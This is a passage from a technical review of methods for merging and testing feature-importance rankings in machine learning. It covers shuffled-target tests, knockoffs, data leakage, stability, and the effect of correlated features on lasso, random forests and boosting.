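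Agreement between methods does not make a ranking reliable if the data contain a misleading feature. Banegas-Luna, Pérez-Sánchez and Martínez-Cortés (2025), in *WISCA*, merged several importance scores for each of six models of cervical cancer risk. For three of the models, the merged scores gave high importance to the sample's identification number. In their data on bicycle rentals, the number of rentals by registered users ranked first for four of the six models. The target was total rentals, the sum of rentals by registered and casual users, so the ranking correctly described what predicted the total but was useless for understanding demand.

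### Shuffling the target

Tests against noise check whether the ranking could have arisen without any real relation between the features and the target. In the broadest test, the analyst reruns the whole procedure on shuffled targets, for example 999 of them. If $b$ of the shuffled runs produce a result at least as good as the real one, the p-value is $(b+1)/1000$.

Mean rank is a poor measure of a ranking's quality because similar methods often agree on the top feature even when the target is random. The best mean rank can then be 1 in both the real and the shuffled data. A better measure is the accuracy, on held-out rows, of a model that uses the top features.

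In a permutation test, the labels must be shuffled before the features are ranked. Neumann and colleagues compared their final models with models trained on shuffled labels and got p-values below 0.001 for all six datasets, but they appear to have chosen the features using the real labels. If so, even pure noise features could pass the test, because they would have been chosen for fitting the real labels by chance and would not fit the shuffled labels as well.

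Also, shuffling the target only tests whether the features as a group are related to it. One strong feature is enough to produce a tiny p-value, whether or not the tenth-ranked feature is related to the target.

### Adding noise features

The analyst can judge individual features by adding features that are certain to be useless and seeing where they rank. Spooner, Mohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *Ensemble feature selection with data-driven thresholding for Alzheimer's disease biomarker discovery*, call these random probes. A probe is usually a shuffled copy of a real feature, so it has the same distribution but no relation to the target. The analyst can then drop features that rank below the probe.

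One probe sets a low bar. If a dataset contains 500 similar noise features, about half of them will outrank a single probe. Boruta, introduced by Kursa and Rudnicki in 2010, sets a higher bar:

1. Add a shuffled copy of every feature.
2. Fit a random forest to the real and shuffled features together.
3. Give each real feature a point if its importance exceeds that of the best shuffled copy.
4. Repeat with new shuffles, and test whether each feature has won points in clearly more or fewer than half of the rounds.

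A feature with an even chance of winning each round would win at least 15 of 20 rounds only 2 percent of the time. Boruta corrects these probabilities for the number of features and labels each feature as confirmed, rejected or undecided.

The proxy $X_2$ would pass this test with enough data. Shuffling a copy of $X_2$ breaks its link with $X_1$ as well as with $Y$, so the real $X_2$ scores well above the copy. Boruta therefore finds features that are related to the target either directly or through other features. If the forest uses impurity importance, the test is also biased against binary features, because a useful one has to score higher than the best shuffled copy of any continuous feature.

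Shuffled copies can also test a whole consensus ranking. The analyst runs them through every method and the merging rule, then notes where the highest-ranked copy falls in the final list. There is little reason to trust the order of the features below it.

### Knockoffs

Knockoffs, the imitation features that Borgonovo and colleagues used as replacement values, can also serve as noise features. Barber and Candès introduced them for linear regression in 2015, and Candès, Fan and colleagues extended them to any model in *Panning for Gold* (2018). Knockoffs copy the correlations between the real features so closely that swapping any feature with its knockoff leaves the joint distribution of all features and knockoffs unchanged.

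The analyst scores all the features and knockoffs together, then subtracts each knockoff's score from its feature's score to get $W_j$. If a feature adds no information about the target once the others are known, $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative.

In the running example, a standard construction gives $X_1$ a knockoff that has correlation 0.8 with $X_1$ and 0.9 with $X_2$. The knockoff of $X_2$ has correlation 0.9 with $X_1$. These are the covariances with $Y$:

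| Feature | Covariance with $Y$ | Its knockoff's covariance with $Y$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| $X_2$ | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| $X_3$ | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| $X_4$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The proxy no longer stands out, because its knockoff is just as good a proxy. The drawback is that $X_1$ scores only slightly higher than its own knockoff and would be hard to detect in a small sample.

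The negative differences tell the analyst how many false selections to expect. If two features have a difference of $-t$ or lower, probably about two useless features have a difference of $t$ or higher. To keep the expected share of false selections to at most $q$, the procedure uses the smallest positive $t$ for which

$$\frac{1+\#\{W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{W_j\ge t\}}\le q ,$$

and selects the features with $W_j\ge t$. If 30 features lie above the threshold and two lie below its negative, the ratio is $3/30=0.1$.

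A merged score can replace a single method's score in the knockoff procedure, as long as swapping a feature with its knockoff swaps their scores. Knockoffs are therefore one of the few ways to give a consensus ranking an error guarantee, and the guarantee holds even if the methods share a bias.

Because of the 1 in the numerator, a limit of 10 percent requires at least ten selections, so the procedure selects nothing if only five features matter and no others reach the threshold. It also requires the joint distribution of the features, which the analyst usually has to estimate. Since knockoffs are random, a new draw can change the selection.

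### Ranking before splitting the data

Many studies support a ranking by fitting a model to the top features and testing its accuracy. The test is valid only if the ranking was computed without the test rows. A noise feature ranks highly when its values happen to match the target in most of the rows used for ranking. If those rows include the test rows, the feature matches the target there too, and the model seems to predict new cases.

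Cross-validation can greatly underestimate the error if the features were selected beforehand using all the data. In *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2009), Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman simulated 50 cases in two equal classes, with 5,000 features that were all noise. They picked the 100 features most correlated with the class, then cross-validated a nearest-neighbour classifier on those features. The average error was 3 percent, although the true error of any classifier on such data is 50 percent.

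To prevent leakage, the analyst repeats the entire ranking inside each cross-validation fold, using only the training rows. Haury and colleagues did this, and also tested genes chosen in one dataset on patients from the others, where leakage is impossible. The two tests gave almost the same accuracy. For genes chosen by t-test, the best method in cross-validation, the average AUC was 0.66 in cross-validation and 0.64 across datasets.

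Khreich and Ayoub are stricter still. In each of their 100 splits, they held out 20 percent of the respondents for testing and another 16 percent for computing permutation importance. They filled in missing values, chose the features and fitted the final model without using the test respondents' data. Leakage would have done little harm with 23,568 people and 77 features, but the precaution matters most in studies with thousands of genes and a hundred patients.

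### Merging and predictive accuracy

In an early study, *On consensus biomarker selection*, Dutkowski and Gambin (2007) merged several rankings of protein measurements from patients with ovarian and prostate cancer. They concluded that a consensus ranking could improve classification and give biologists a single list to study.

Haury and colleagues found no such gain four years later, although they merged bootstrap rankings from one method instead of rankings from different methods. They tested eight methods, each alone and with three ways of merging, on four breast cancer datasets. A simple classifier using 100 genes chosen by the t-test had an AUC of 0.66 without merging and 0.65 with any kind of merging. With 100 random genes, the AUC was 0.62, and no method did significantly better. So many genes carry some information about the outcome that 100 random ones do nearly as well as a careful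 choice, so merging can improve the result only slightly. The gap between chosen and random genes was wider with smaller sets.

Neumann and colleagues did merge different methods. They rescaled the scores from eight methods, added them up for each feature, kept the features with above-average totals and fitted a logistic regression to those. They compared this model with a logistic regression on all the features and another on the features chosen by just one of the eight methods, a permutation importance based on AUC.

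| Dataset | Cases | All features | Single method | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death after heart attack | 406 | 0.758 | 0.757 | 0.776 |
| Liver fibrosis | 101 | 0.493 | 0.681 | 0.746 |
| Liver fibrosis, second dataset (FLIP) | 103 | 0.759 | 0.723 | 0.761 |
| Heart scans | 267 | 0.807 | 0.856 | 0.865 |
| Sonar | 208 | 0.792 | 0.840 | 0.862 |
| Breast tumours | 569 | 0.611 | 0.987 | 0.991 |

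The consensus had the highest AUC in all six comparisons, but it beat the single method significantly only for breast tumours, where the difference was 0.004. If each method were equally likely to win each comparison, one of them would win all six about 3 percent of the time, so the results are some evidence of a small gain. However, the study compared the consensus with only one of the eight methods it combines. It also appears to have used all the rows to choose features, which may have inflated the AUCs for both.

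The improvements over the full feature set are less impressive than they look. An AUC of 0.611 for breast tumours suggests that unpenalised logistic regression failed with 30 features, and almost any feature selection would have fixed that.

The 2020 RNA study is a better test because Polewko-Klim and Rudnicki compared the consensus with each of its four filters at equal list lengths. They used gene activity to distinguish tumours from normal tissue in four cancers, each with 564 to 1,205 samples and about 20,200 genes. Inside every fold, they ranked the genes with each filter and took the union of the four top lists as the consensus. Its accuracy was roughly in the middle of the four filters' accuracies. It came close to the best filter in only one cancer, and only with more than 40 genes.

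Polewko-Klim and Rudnicki found that the best filter differed between cancers. A rank test performed best for breast cancer, while a filter that looks for pairs of interacting genes was clearly best for one type of kidney cancer. They conclude that analysts should try several methods and use the best one for their data. That seems right if accuracy is the only goal and the methods are compared using only the training data. Using a consensus instead protects against picking the worst method.

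### Merging and stability

The case for merging rankings is stronger for stability, though this also depends on the test. Spooner and colleagues ran each selection method on many subsamples of data from two Alzheimer's studies and merged the results. Merging improved stability by up to 34 percent over running the same methods once, without reducing accuracy.

Haury and colleagues measured stability both on samples that shared most of their patients and on samples that shared none. For one method, recursive elimination with a support vector machine, merging rankings improved stability only when the samples overlapped. The test without shared patients was a much better predictor of the method's behaviour on a new dataset, presumably because samples with mostly the same patients also share chance patterns.

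The December 2025 study by Luo and colleagues has this weakness because it used tenfold cross-validation, in which any two training sets share eight ninths of their rows. The study used robust rank aggregation to merge the rankings from five filters on six datasets of metabolites or genes, kept the top features and selected among them with L1-regularised logistic regression. Stability averaged 0.84 across the six datasets when a merged ranking was the first step, compared with 0.62 for L1 regression alone and 0.55 for stability selection.

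Among merging rules, robust rank aggregation had an average stability of 0.77, compared with 0.67 for the mean rank. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the rules. The study lacks a comparison with a single filter. Any screening step that removes most of the features might stabilise the regression that follows, so the gain may have little to do with merging.

One of its results also needs checking. On data from 54 rats in three treatment groups, with 10,283 metabolites, five selection methods reached accuracies between 0.37 and 0.56 without the merged ranking. With the merged ranking, Luo and colleagues report accuracies close to 1 for all the methods they tried, and 0.81 for their default settings. Few of the metabolites in the final set differed significantly between the groups. The researchers say they ranked the features on the training rows only, but leakage would produce a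 jump of this size.

Stability and accuracy need not go together. In the RNA study, the rank test had a stability between 0.7 and 0.8. The filter for interacting pairs was usually below 0.2, yet it gave the best predictions for kidney cancer. Many different sets of genes can predict equally well, so an unstable list may be good enough for prediction but still a poor guide to which genes matter.

### Data with known answers

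Researchers can check whether merging finds the right features by using artificial data, where those features are known. Banegas-Luna and colleagues created six datasets, each with 10 to 75 features, three or four of which determined the target. They trained six kinds of model on each dataset and merged the scores from several explanation methods. Their merging rule, WISCA, rescales the scores and gives less weight to explanations of uncertain predictions. It ranked the right features first for every model in four of the six datasets.

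This was more reliable than voting, which did badly when a model predicted poorly, and much better than the geometric mean, which becomes zero if any one score is zero. But WISCA mostly matched the best individual method, usually forest importance or permutation importance, and the coefficients of a linear model did about as well. That still has some value, because the best method isn't known in advance. However, the features were generated independently, which made the test easier because no proxy like $X_2$ could mislead the methods.

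Known answers lose their value as a test once the analyst has used them to tune the ranking. That may have happened with the four cancer genes in *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026). These are the genes' ranks among about 11,000 candidates:

| Gene | Best single method | Merged, preset weights | Merged, tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
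| TP53 | 79 | 5 | 5 |
| BRCA1 | 900 | 149 | 72 |
| ESR1 | 20 | 70 | 70 |
| MYC | 27 | 151 | 54 |

The preset weights are the fairer test, because the study does not state exactly what the search for the tuned weights optimised. The search also gave two of the four methods a weight of zero, so the tuned consensus uses only two methods. A simple check would be to tune the weights on three genes and record the rank of the fourth, leaving out each gene in turn.

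### The debate about disagreement

Related research examines what to do when methods for explaining individual predictions disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They compared six explanation methods on four datasets, measuring, for example, how many top features two explanations share and whether those features have the same order and sign. The methods often disagreed. Data scientists faced with conflicting explanations mostly resolved them with ad hoc rules, such as trusting a favourite method.

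One reply is that the methods answer different questions. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) showed that eight popular explanation methods all approximate the model with a simpler one near the case being explained. They differ in what counts as near and in how they measure the approximation's error, and no method is best for every choice. On this view, the analyst should decide which approximation matters and pick the method accordingly.

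In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) added a penalty to the training of neural networks so that different explanation methods would agree about the finished model. The penalty increased agreement, with some trade-off against accuracy. Training for agreement may make a model easier to describe, but the resulting agreement is no longer evidence that the explanation is right about the world.

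The most useful reply for rankings is *Partial Order in Chaos* by Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2023). They consider the Rashomon set, all the models that predict about equally well on the same data, and rank one feature above another only if it matters more in every model in the set. Other pairs stay unordered. An analyst can apply the same rule to a panel of methods. In the running example, mutual information, the tree formula and lasso all put $X_1$ above $X_2$, and both $X_1$ and $X_3$ above $X_4$. The rule leaves $X_3$ unordered relative to $X_1$ and $X_2$. It also leaves $X_2$ and $X_4$ unordered, because lasso ties them. This partial order gives less information than a full ranking, but it doesn't depend on the merging rule.

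### What to publish with a consensus ranking

A reader can judge a consensus ranking only if the authors publish more than the merged list. The following would be enough in most cases:

- the question that the ranking is meant to answer, and the methods, settings, merging rule and treatment of ties;
- each feature's rank under every method, next to its merged rank;
- an interval for each merged rank from resampling the rows, and the share of rows that two resamples have in common;
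- the range of each feature's rank when the authors leave out one family of methods at a time;
- the position of the best shuffled feature in the merged list;
- the accuracy of a model that uses the top features, with the ranking redone inside every fold, next to the accuracy of each single method and of random features for lists of the same length.

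## What correlated features do to a ranking

Suppose a dataset contains the same measurement twice, under two names. In the running example, let $X_5$ be an exact copy of $X_3$. The copy adds no information, and no model can predict $Y$ any better than before. The scores of $X_3$ still change for two of the three usual methods:

| Score | $X_3$ without the copy | $X_3$ and $X_5$ together |
|---|---|---|
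| Mutual information (nats) | 0.139 | 0.139 each |
| Tree formula (nats) | 0.206 | 0.094 each |
| Lasso coefficient at penalty 0.1 | 0.7 | any two non-negative numbers that add up to 0.7 |

Mutual information scores each feature separately, so both copies get full credit. A forest's trees split on one copy or the other, which divides the credit between them. $X_1$ now scores 0.187 by the tree formula and the proxy $X_2$ scores 0.111, so $X_3$ falls from first place to a tie for third, behind a feature that has no effect on $Y$.

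In lasso, every division of the 0.7 between the two coefficients gives the same predictions and the same penalty, so the split depends on the software. A program that updates one coefficient at a time will usually assign the whole 0.7 to the column it reaches first.

Near-copies, such as the radius, perimeter and area of the same tumour, are more common and harder to deal with than exact copies, which are easy to find and delete.

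### First-mover bias in boosting

Gradient boosting can give two almost interchangeable features very different importances. A tiny difference in the sample determines which of them the first tree uses. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that the errors remaining after this tree make the same feature more likely to be chosen, so later trees keep using it.

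The argument seems to depend on how trees split. If each step instead fitted a small part of a straight-line effect of feature A, the remaining errors' covariance with A would fall by more than their covariance with its near-copy B, and the next step would use B. A split on A leaves a jump in the errors at one value of A, and A presumably has the advantage because another split on A can correct this jump more precisely than a split on B.

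The team tested the effect on five equally important features with pairwise correlations of 0.9, so each feature's fair share of the group's importance was 20 percent. In a single model, the leading feature's share kept growing as they added trees. When they divided the same number of trees among independently trained models and averaged the importances, its share stayed flat.

A bigger model therefore makes the ranking less reproducible. At a correlation of 0.9, the ranking's stability across repeated runs was 0.938 for one model with about 15,000 trees, 0.958 for an ordinary tuned model, and about 0.977 for averages over independent models. On breast tumour data, stability was 0.376 for a single tuned model and 0.925 for the average. Random forests avoid this bias because their trees do not depend on each other.

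### When lasso keeps one of two

Statisticians often describe lasso as picking one feature from a correlated group and dropping the rest. This is only partly true. Take two features with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, each with a true effect of 1 on the target. With unlimited data, symmetry gives both the same coefficient $b$. Each then has a covariance of $(1+\rho)(1-b)$ with the residual, and setting this equal to the penalty $\lambda$ gives

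$$b=1-\frac{\lambda}{1+\rho}.$$

With a correlation of 0.9 and a penalty of 0.1, both coefficients are 0.947. Correlation alone does not make lasso drop either feature.

In a finite sample, chance separates the two. Suppose that their covariances with the target are $c$ and $c-d$. The first feature enters the model at penalty $c$. As its coefficient grows, it also uses up part of the second feature's covariance with the residual, which delays the second feature until the penalty reaches

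$$c-\frac{d}{1-\rho}.$$

At a correlation of 0.99, the delay is 100 times the chance difference $d$. Closer copies have a smaller $d$, but this only partly offsets the larger multiplier. With noise variance $\sigma^2$ and $n$ rows, the typical delay is $\sqrt{2\sigma^2/(n(1-\rho))}$.

With 120 rows, a noise variance of 1 and a penalty of 0.1, lasso almost always keeps both features when their correlation is 0.9. It drops one of them in about 14 percent of samples at 0.99, and in about 64 percent at 0.999. The usual description, that lasso keeps one of two correlated features and drops the other, therefore fits nearly identical features in small samples.

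### Vote splitting

Stability selection counts how often lasso selects each feature, so if lasso alternates between two near-copies, each is selected about half the time. Faletto and Bien (2022) prove in *Cluster Stability Selection* that this can make a weaker feature rank above both.

In their model, the target depends on a hidden variable $Z$, a weaker feature $W$ and noise:

$$Y=\beta Z+W+\varepsilon,\qquad \beta>1 .$$

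The analyst cannot observe $Z$, but has two equally good proxies, $P_1$ and $P_2$, each equal to $Z$ plus a little noise of its own. Lasso stops once two features have entered. As the sample grows, the probability that it selects $W$ and one proxy approaches 1, with either proxy equally likely. The selection frequencies therefore approach 1/2 for each proxy and 1 for $W$. Stability selection ranks $W$ first, although either proxy alone would predict $Y$ better than $W$ would.

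The theorem holds only under narrow conditions. The noise in the proxies has to shrink at a set rate as the sample grows, and $\beta$ has to be only slightly above 1, because otherwise the second proxy could enter before $W$. The guarantee is also weak in any real sample. The probability that $P_1$ enters first and $W$ second is at least

$$\frac12-C\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)^{7/2}\,\frac{(\ln n)^{3/2}}{n^{1/4}},$$

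where $C$ is a constant with no stated value. If $C$ were 1, this bound would be negative until the dataset had hundreds of trillions of rows.

Faletto and Bien's simulation is better evidence for ordinary datasets. It had 200 observations and 100 features, of which ten were proxies that each had a 0.9 correlation with $Z$, ten were weaker features that affected the target directly, and 80 were noise. The coefficient was 1.5 for $Z$ and $1, 1/\sqrt2, 1/\sqrt3$ and so on for the weaker features. Each proxy alone accounted for 1.82 units of the target's variance, compared with 1 for the strongest of the weaker features.

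Stability selection nevertheless ranked many of the weaker features above all ten proxies. Across 1,000 simulated datasets, its top features predicted worse than the first features on the ordinary lasso path for most list lengths. It was also the most stable method for most lengths, because it consistently left out the proxies.

### Irrelevant features in first place

The methods can also agree on the wrong features. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, generated 1,000 rows with five features (separate from those of the running example) and the target $Y=X_1+X_2+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ has variance 1. The other three features had no effect on $Y$, but each had a correlation of 0.8 with every other feature. When $X_1$ and $X_2$ also had a correlation of 0.8 with each other, a random forest gave those two the highest impurity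 importance (MDI). When the correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$ was 0.5 instead, the three irrelevant features scored highest on average over 1,000 runs.

The covariances explain the reversal. At a correlation of 0.5, each relevant feature has a covariance of $1+0.5=1.5$ with the target. Each irrelevant feature picks up 0.8 from both relevant ones, a total of 1.6, so it predicts the target better on its own. Mutual information and lasso's order of entry also put the irrelevant features first, even with unlimited data:

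| | Mutual information (nats) | Penalty at which it enters lasso | Lasso coefficient at penalty 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each relevant feature | 0.41 | 0.3 | 0.67 |
| Each irrelevant feature | 0.51 | 1.6 | 0.17 |

Only the coefficients at a low penalty put the relevant features first.

Fröhlich and colleagues correct for correlation while growing the forest. At each node, they reweight the cases separately for each candidate feature so that it has little or no correlation with the others, then choose the best split. This improved the rankings in their simulations. But strong reweighting puts most of the weight on a few cases, so the analyst has to give up some predictive accuracy to get a better ranking.

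### The range of importance across good models

Near-copies also enlarge the Rashomon set, because they let many different models predict about equally well. In 2019, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed reporting a feature's lowest and highest importance across the set, a range they called model class reliance. They measured a model's reliance on a feature much as permutation importance does.

For linear models in the running example, the range can be worked out exactly. The smallest possible squared error is 1. Across all linear models with an error of at most 1.05, permutation importance runs between these limits:

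| Feature | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0.55 | 4.35 |
| $X_2$ | −0.02 | 0.45 |
| $X_3$ | 0.92 | 1.64 |

The high value for $X_1$ comes from a model with coefficients of 1.5 for $X_1$ and −0.5 for $X_2$, which largely cancel out. Every model in this set ranks both $X_1$ and $X_3$ above the proxy, but their order varies between models.

The result depends on which models count as equally good. If the analyst accepts errors of up to 1.06, some of the accepted models rank $X_2$ above $X_1$. Such models first appear at an error of about 1.055, and no general rule determines how much error to accept.

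Caraker and colleagues describe how later work developed the idea. Dong and Rudin (2020) plotted the feature importances of all the good models as a cloud, which shows, for example, whether one feature matters more when another matters less. Chen and colleagues (2024) extended the analysis to gradient boosting.

### An impossibility theorem

If good models disagree about two features, no single ranking can agree with all of them. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this observation into a theorem about three properties:

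- A ranking is **faithful** to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first a higher importance.
- It is **stable** if it is the same for every model.
- It is **complete** if it orders every pair of features, with no ties.

Suppose model $f$ gives feature $j$ a higher importance than feature $k$, and model $g$ does the opposite. No ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete. A complete ranking has to put one of the two features above the other, and a stable ranking has to use the same order for both models. Either order contradicts the importances in one of the models, so the ranking is not faithful to that model.

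The proof applies to any two models that disagree, regardless of their accuracy or whether their features are correlated. The practical question is when good models disagree. Caraker and colleagues argue separately that if two features have the same relation to the target and to all the other features, swapping them in a good model produces an equally good model with their importances swapped.

Highly correlated features are not always interchangeable. In the running example, $X_1$ and $X_2$ have a correlation of 0.9, but exchanging them in the best model raises its error from 1 to 1.2. In the breast tumour data, the largest perimeter and largest area of the cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance. Their flip rate, which is how often their order changes when XGBoost is retrained, was 48 percent. Average area and average number of concave points have a correlation of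 0.82 but clearly different importance, and their flip rate was 2 percent.

### Added assumptions about boosting and lasso

Caraker and colleagues also calculate how unequal the importances of two correlated features become in particular types of model. These results need assumptions that the theorem does not. For boosting, they assume that importance is proportional to the number of splits on a feature, and that the first feature used gets $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as many splits as the others in its group. They then counted the splits in XGBoost models of simulated data:

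| Tree depth | Correlation 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| 3 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| 6 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.28 | 2.49 | 2.62 |
| Assumed ratio | 1.33 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |

At high correlations, the real imbalance is far smaller than assumed, and with trees of depth 3 it hardly depends on correlation. A corrected formula with one fitted constant describes the trees of depth 1 fairly well.

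The paper assumes that lasso selects exactly one feature from each correlated group, which would make the ratio of importances infinite at any positive correlation. The two features with equal effects are a counterexample, because both have a coefficient of $1-\lambda/(1+\rho)$ and so their ratio is 1. The paper includes no experiment with lasso.

Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. This confirms that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe real models.

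### How common reversals are

Caraker and colleagues measured how often rankings reverse in practice by training 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They compared pairs of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one such pair, the less common order appeared in more than 10 percent of the models. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68 percent) were unstable. The share was 35 percent among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 percent among the rest.

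The paper calls 68 percent a conservative lower bound because 20 models can miss a moderately unstable pair. But they can also make a mostly stable pair look unstable. A pair that reverses in only 5 percent of models has about an 8 percent chance of passing the threshold, and a dataset with 50 such pairs would almost certainly have at least one that passes. One pair is enough to make a dataset count as unstable, even if both features rank near the bottom. The survey shows that reversals are widespread, but gives little evidence of how often they affect the features that analysts care about.

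Even one reversal in a ranking matters in some uses, such as telling loan applicants the main reason they were refused. The same team simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated income features and trained 25 models. Of the 6,602 applicants who were refused, 43 percent would have received a different main reason depending on which model the lender used.

### Averaging models and reporting ties

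Under the theorem, an analyst can still give up completeness. Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models independently, averaging each feature's importance, and reporting a tie when the data do not clearly separate two features. They count two features as tied when the average difference between their importances, divided by its standard error across models, is below 1.96.

The number of models needed depends on the pair. If the true average difference is $\Delta$ and its standard deviation across models is $\sigma$, the averaged order is wrong at most 5 percent of the time when

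$$M\ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

In simulated data with correlations from 0.5 to 0.9, averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate within correlated groups from 16–19 percent to 3–4 percent. The perimeter and area of the tumour nuclei were harder to separate. Their flip rate was 45 percent with one model or ten, 30 percent with 25 and zero with 50. The zero is probably an artefact, because the team had only 50 models, so every average of 50 was the same. The pair needs about 120 models according to the team's formula.

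Averaging over seeds also removes only the variation due to seeds. Two features with identical roles will still differ slightly in any one dataset. With enough models, whichever feature happens to look better in that sample will have the better average, and the test will no longer result in a tie, even though a new sample could reverse the order. To get ties that reflect the uncertainty in the data, the analyst has to resample the rows as well.

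Averaging also does not restore the credit that near-copies lose to each other. If ten proxies each receive a tenth of the importance, averaging makes the division more even, but all ten can still rank below a weaker feature that has no copies.

### Ranking groups instead of features

Ranking groups of correlated features fixes this problem. Faletto and Bien propose cluster stability selection, which counts how often lasso selects at least one member of a group. If lasso alternates between two proxies, each has a selection frequency of 1/2, but their group has a frequency of 1. The analyst can then use the group's most frequently selected member, a simple average of the members, or an average weighted by their selection frequencies.

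In the simulation with ten proxies, keeping one member per group gave better predictions than stability selection or lasso, and averaging the members improved them further. Faletto and Bien gave the method the correct groups in that test. They also used estimated groups to predict flowering time in 1,058 thale cress plants from 1,000 genetic variants, and the weighted average had the lowest prediction error.

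Large groups get higher group frequencies, even when all their features are noise. If lasso selects each of 50 unrelated noise features 2 percent of the time, independently of each other, it selects at least one of them 64 percent of the time. Highly correlated noise features behave more like a single feature, so this bias is worst for groups whose features are only weakly correlated.

Some grouping methods can put weakly correlated features in the same group. *TangledFeatures* (Sunny, 2025) links every pair of features whose correlation exceeds a threshold and treats each connected set as a group. If A is linked to B and B to C, all three end up together, even if A and C are only weakly correlated. The method then keeps the member of each group with the highest average importance across many forests. On data about the shape of a small molecule, it gave nearly identical rankings across ten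 resamples. The loss of accuracy was mostly small, but in one case the share of variance that XGBoost explained fell from 0.80 to 0.60.

### Partial credit for similar features

Zhang, Bien and Taeb (2025), in *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors*, avoid fixed groups by giving a feature partial credit when lasso or another selection method picks a similar one. For a single feature, the credit is the share of its variance that a linear regression on the selected features explains.

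Two genes in the breast cancer data have a correlation of 0.974. If a method selected one in half of the subsamples and the other in the rest, each would have an ordinary selection frequency of 0.5. If each gene also gets partial credit, equal to the squared correlation, when the other is selected, each scores about $0.5+0.5\times0.974^2=0.97$. The procedure then lists several alternative sets of features instead of one, and avoids putting highly correlated features in the same set.

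Zhang and colleagues compared three methods on one artificial dataset, keeping features or groups with a stability of at least 0.8:

| Method | Features kept | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Stability selection | 0 | 17.38 |
| Cluster stability selection | 8 | 9.20 |
| Subspace method (partial credit) | 12 | 0.32 |

The first error comes from a model with no features, so a lower threshold might have narrowed the gap. The example still shows how badly vote splitting can hurt a model when an analyst applies a fixed threshold.

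Partial credit does not distinguish a relevant feature from its proxy. In the running example, if lasso selects $X_1$ in every subsample, $X_2$ scores at least 0.81 and passes the same threshold. This is fine for listing interchangeable predictors, but not for finding the features that add information of their own.

### Removing the correlation first

Another approach removes the correlations before the lasso is fitted. In *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation*, Nouraie, Smith and Muller (2025) go through the features in order, replace each one with the part that the earlier features cannot predict, and rescale that part to a standard length. They then apply stability selection to the new features.

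The ranking depends on the order of the features. In the running example, if $X_1$ comes before $X_2$, what remains of $X_2$ has no covariance with $Y$, and lasso drops it. If $X_2$ comes first, it keeps its covariance of 0.9 while that of $X_1$ falls from 1 to 0.44, and the proxy $X_2$ then outranks both relevant features.

Nouraie and colleagues therefore sort the features first, using a screening method designed for correlated data. They tested this step by leaving it out of a simulation with 50 rows and 500 features, where the relevant feature came last in each of five correlated groups. Selection was still more stable than with ordinary lasso, but it included none of the relevant features, so its F1 score was zero.

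*A Stable Lasso* uses the same kind of initial ranking but leaves the features unchanged. It multiplies the penalty on the feature ranked $r$ by $1-1/r$, so the second feature gets half the usual penalty and the tenth gets 90 percent. In simulations with 100 rows and 1,000 features in five highly correlated groups, it had a higher F1 score than ordinary lasso and several other weighted versions at every selection threshold. An adaptive lasso, with weights based on a first lasso fit, was more stable but much less accurate.

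Both methods compute their initial ranking once, from all the rows, and reuse it in every subsample, so their stability figures leave out the variation that a new sample would cause in that ranking. In the stable lasso, the top-ranked feature is not penalised, so it will have a nonzero coefficient in practically every subsample whether or not it is relevant. A fairer test would recompute the initial ranking in each subsample.

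### Whether merging methods helps

One might hope that mutual information, trees and lasso would compensate for each other, since each treats near-copies differently. The duplicate of $X_3$ shows that they need not. If lasso gives its whole coefficient to $X_3$ and none to the copy, the ranks are:

| Feature | Mutual information | Tree formula | Lasso | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
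| $X_2$ | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.67 |
| $X_3$ | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 3.00 |
| $X_5$ (copy of $X_3$) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 3.67 |
| $X_4$ | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.67 |

Without the copy, $X_3$ ranked above $X_2$. Adding a redundant column has reversed them, and the mean ranks give no hint of the reason.

Merging rankings does not reliably settle the order of two near-copies either. Suppose mutual information ranks them 5th and 6th, a forest ranks them 6th and 5th, and boosting ranks them 3rd and 40th. The first two methods cancel out, so the merged order depends on boosting, the least stable of the three. If retraining the boosted model swaps its two ranks, the merged order swaps as well, whether the analyst uses the mean or the median.

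There is little direct evidence on merging rankings from different families of methods when features are correlated. The closest comes from Caraker and colleagues, who compared SHAP and permutation importance on the breast tumour data. Of the 180 pairs of features that were unstable under SHAP, 175 were also unstable under permutation importance. About 164 would be expected by chance, because 91 percent of all pairs were unstable under permutation importance. The two methods' flip rates were moderately correlated (0.46).

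The five features in Fröhlich and colleagues' simulation are a harder case. Mutual information, forest importance and lasso's order of entry all rank the three irrelevant features first, so any sensible merging rule will too. If lasso instead ranks features by their coefficients at a low penalty, it alone puts the two relevant features first, but the other two methods still outweigh it. If the irrelevant features tie within each method, their mean rank is 2.67, against 3.5 for the relevant ones.

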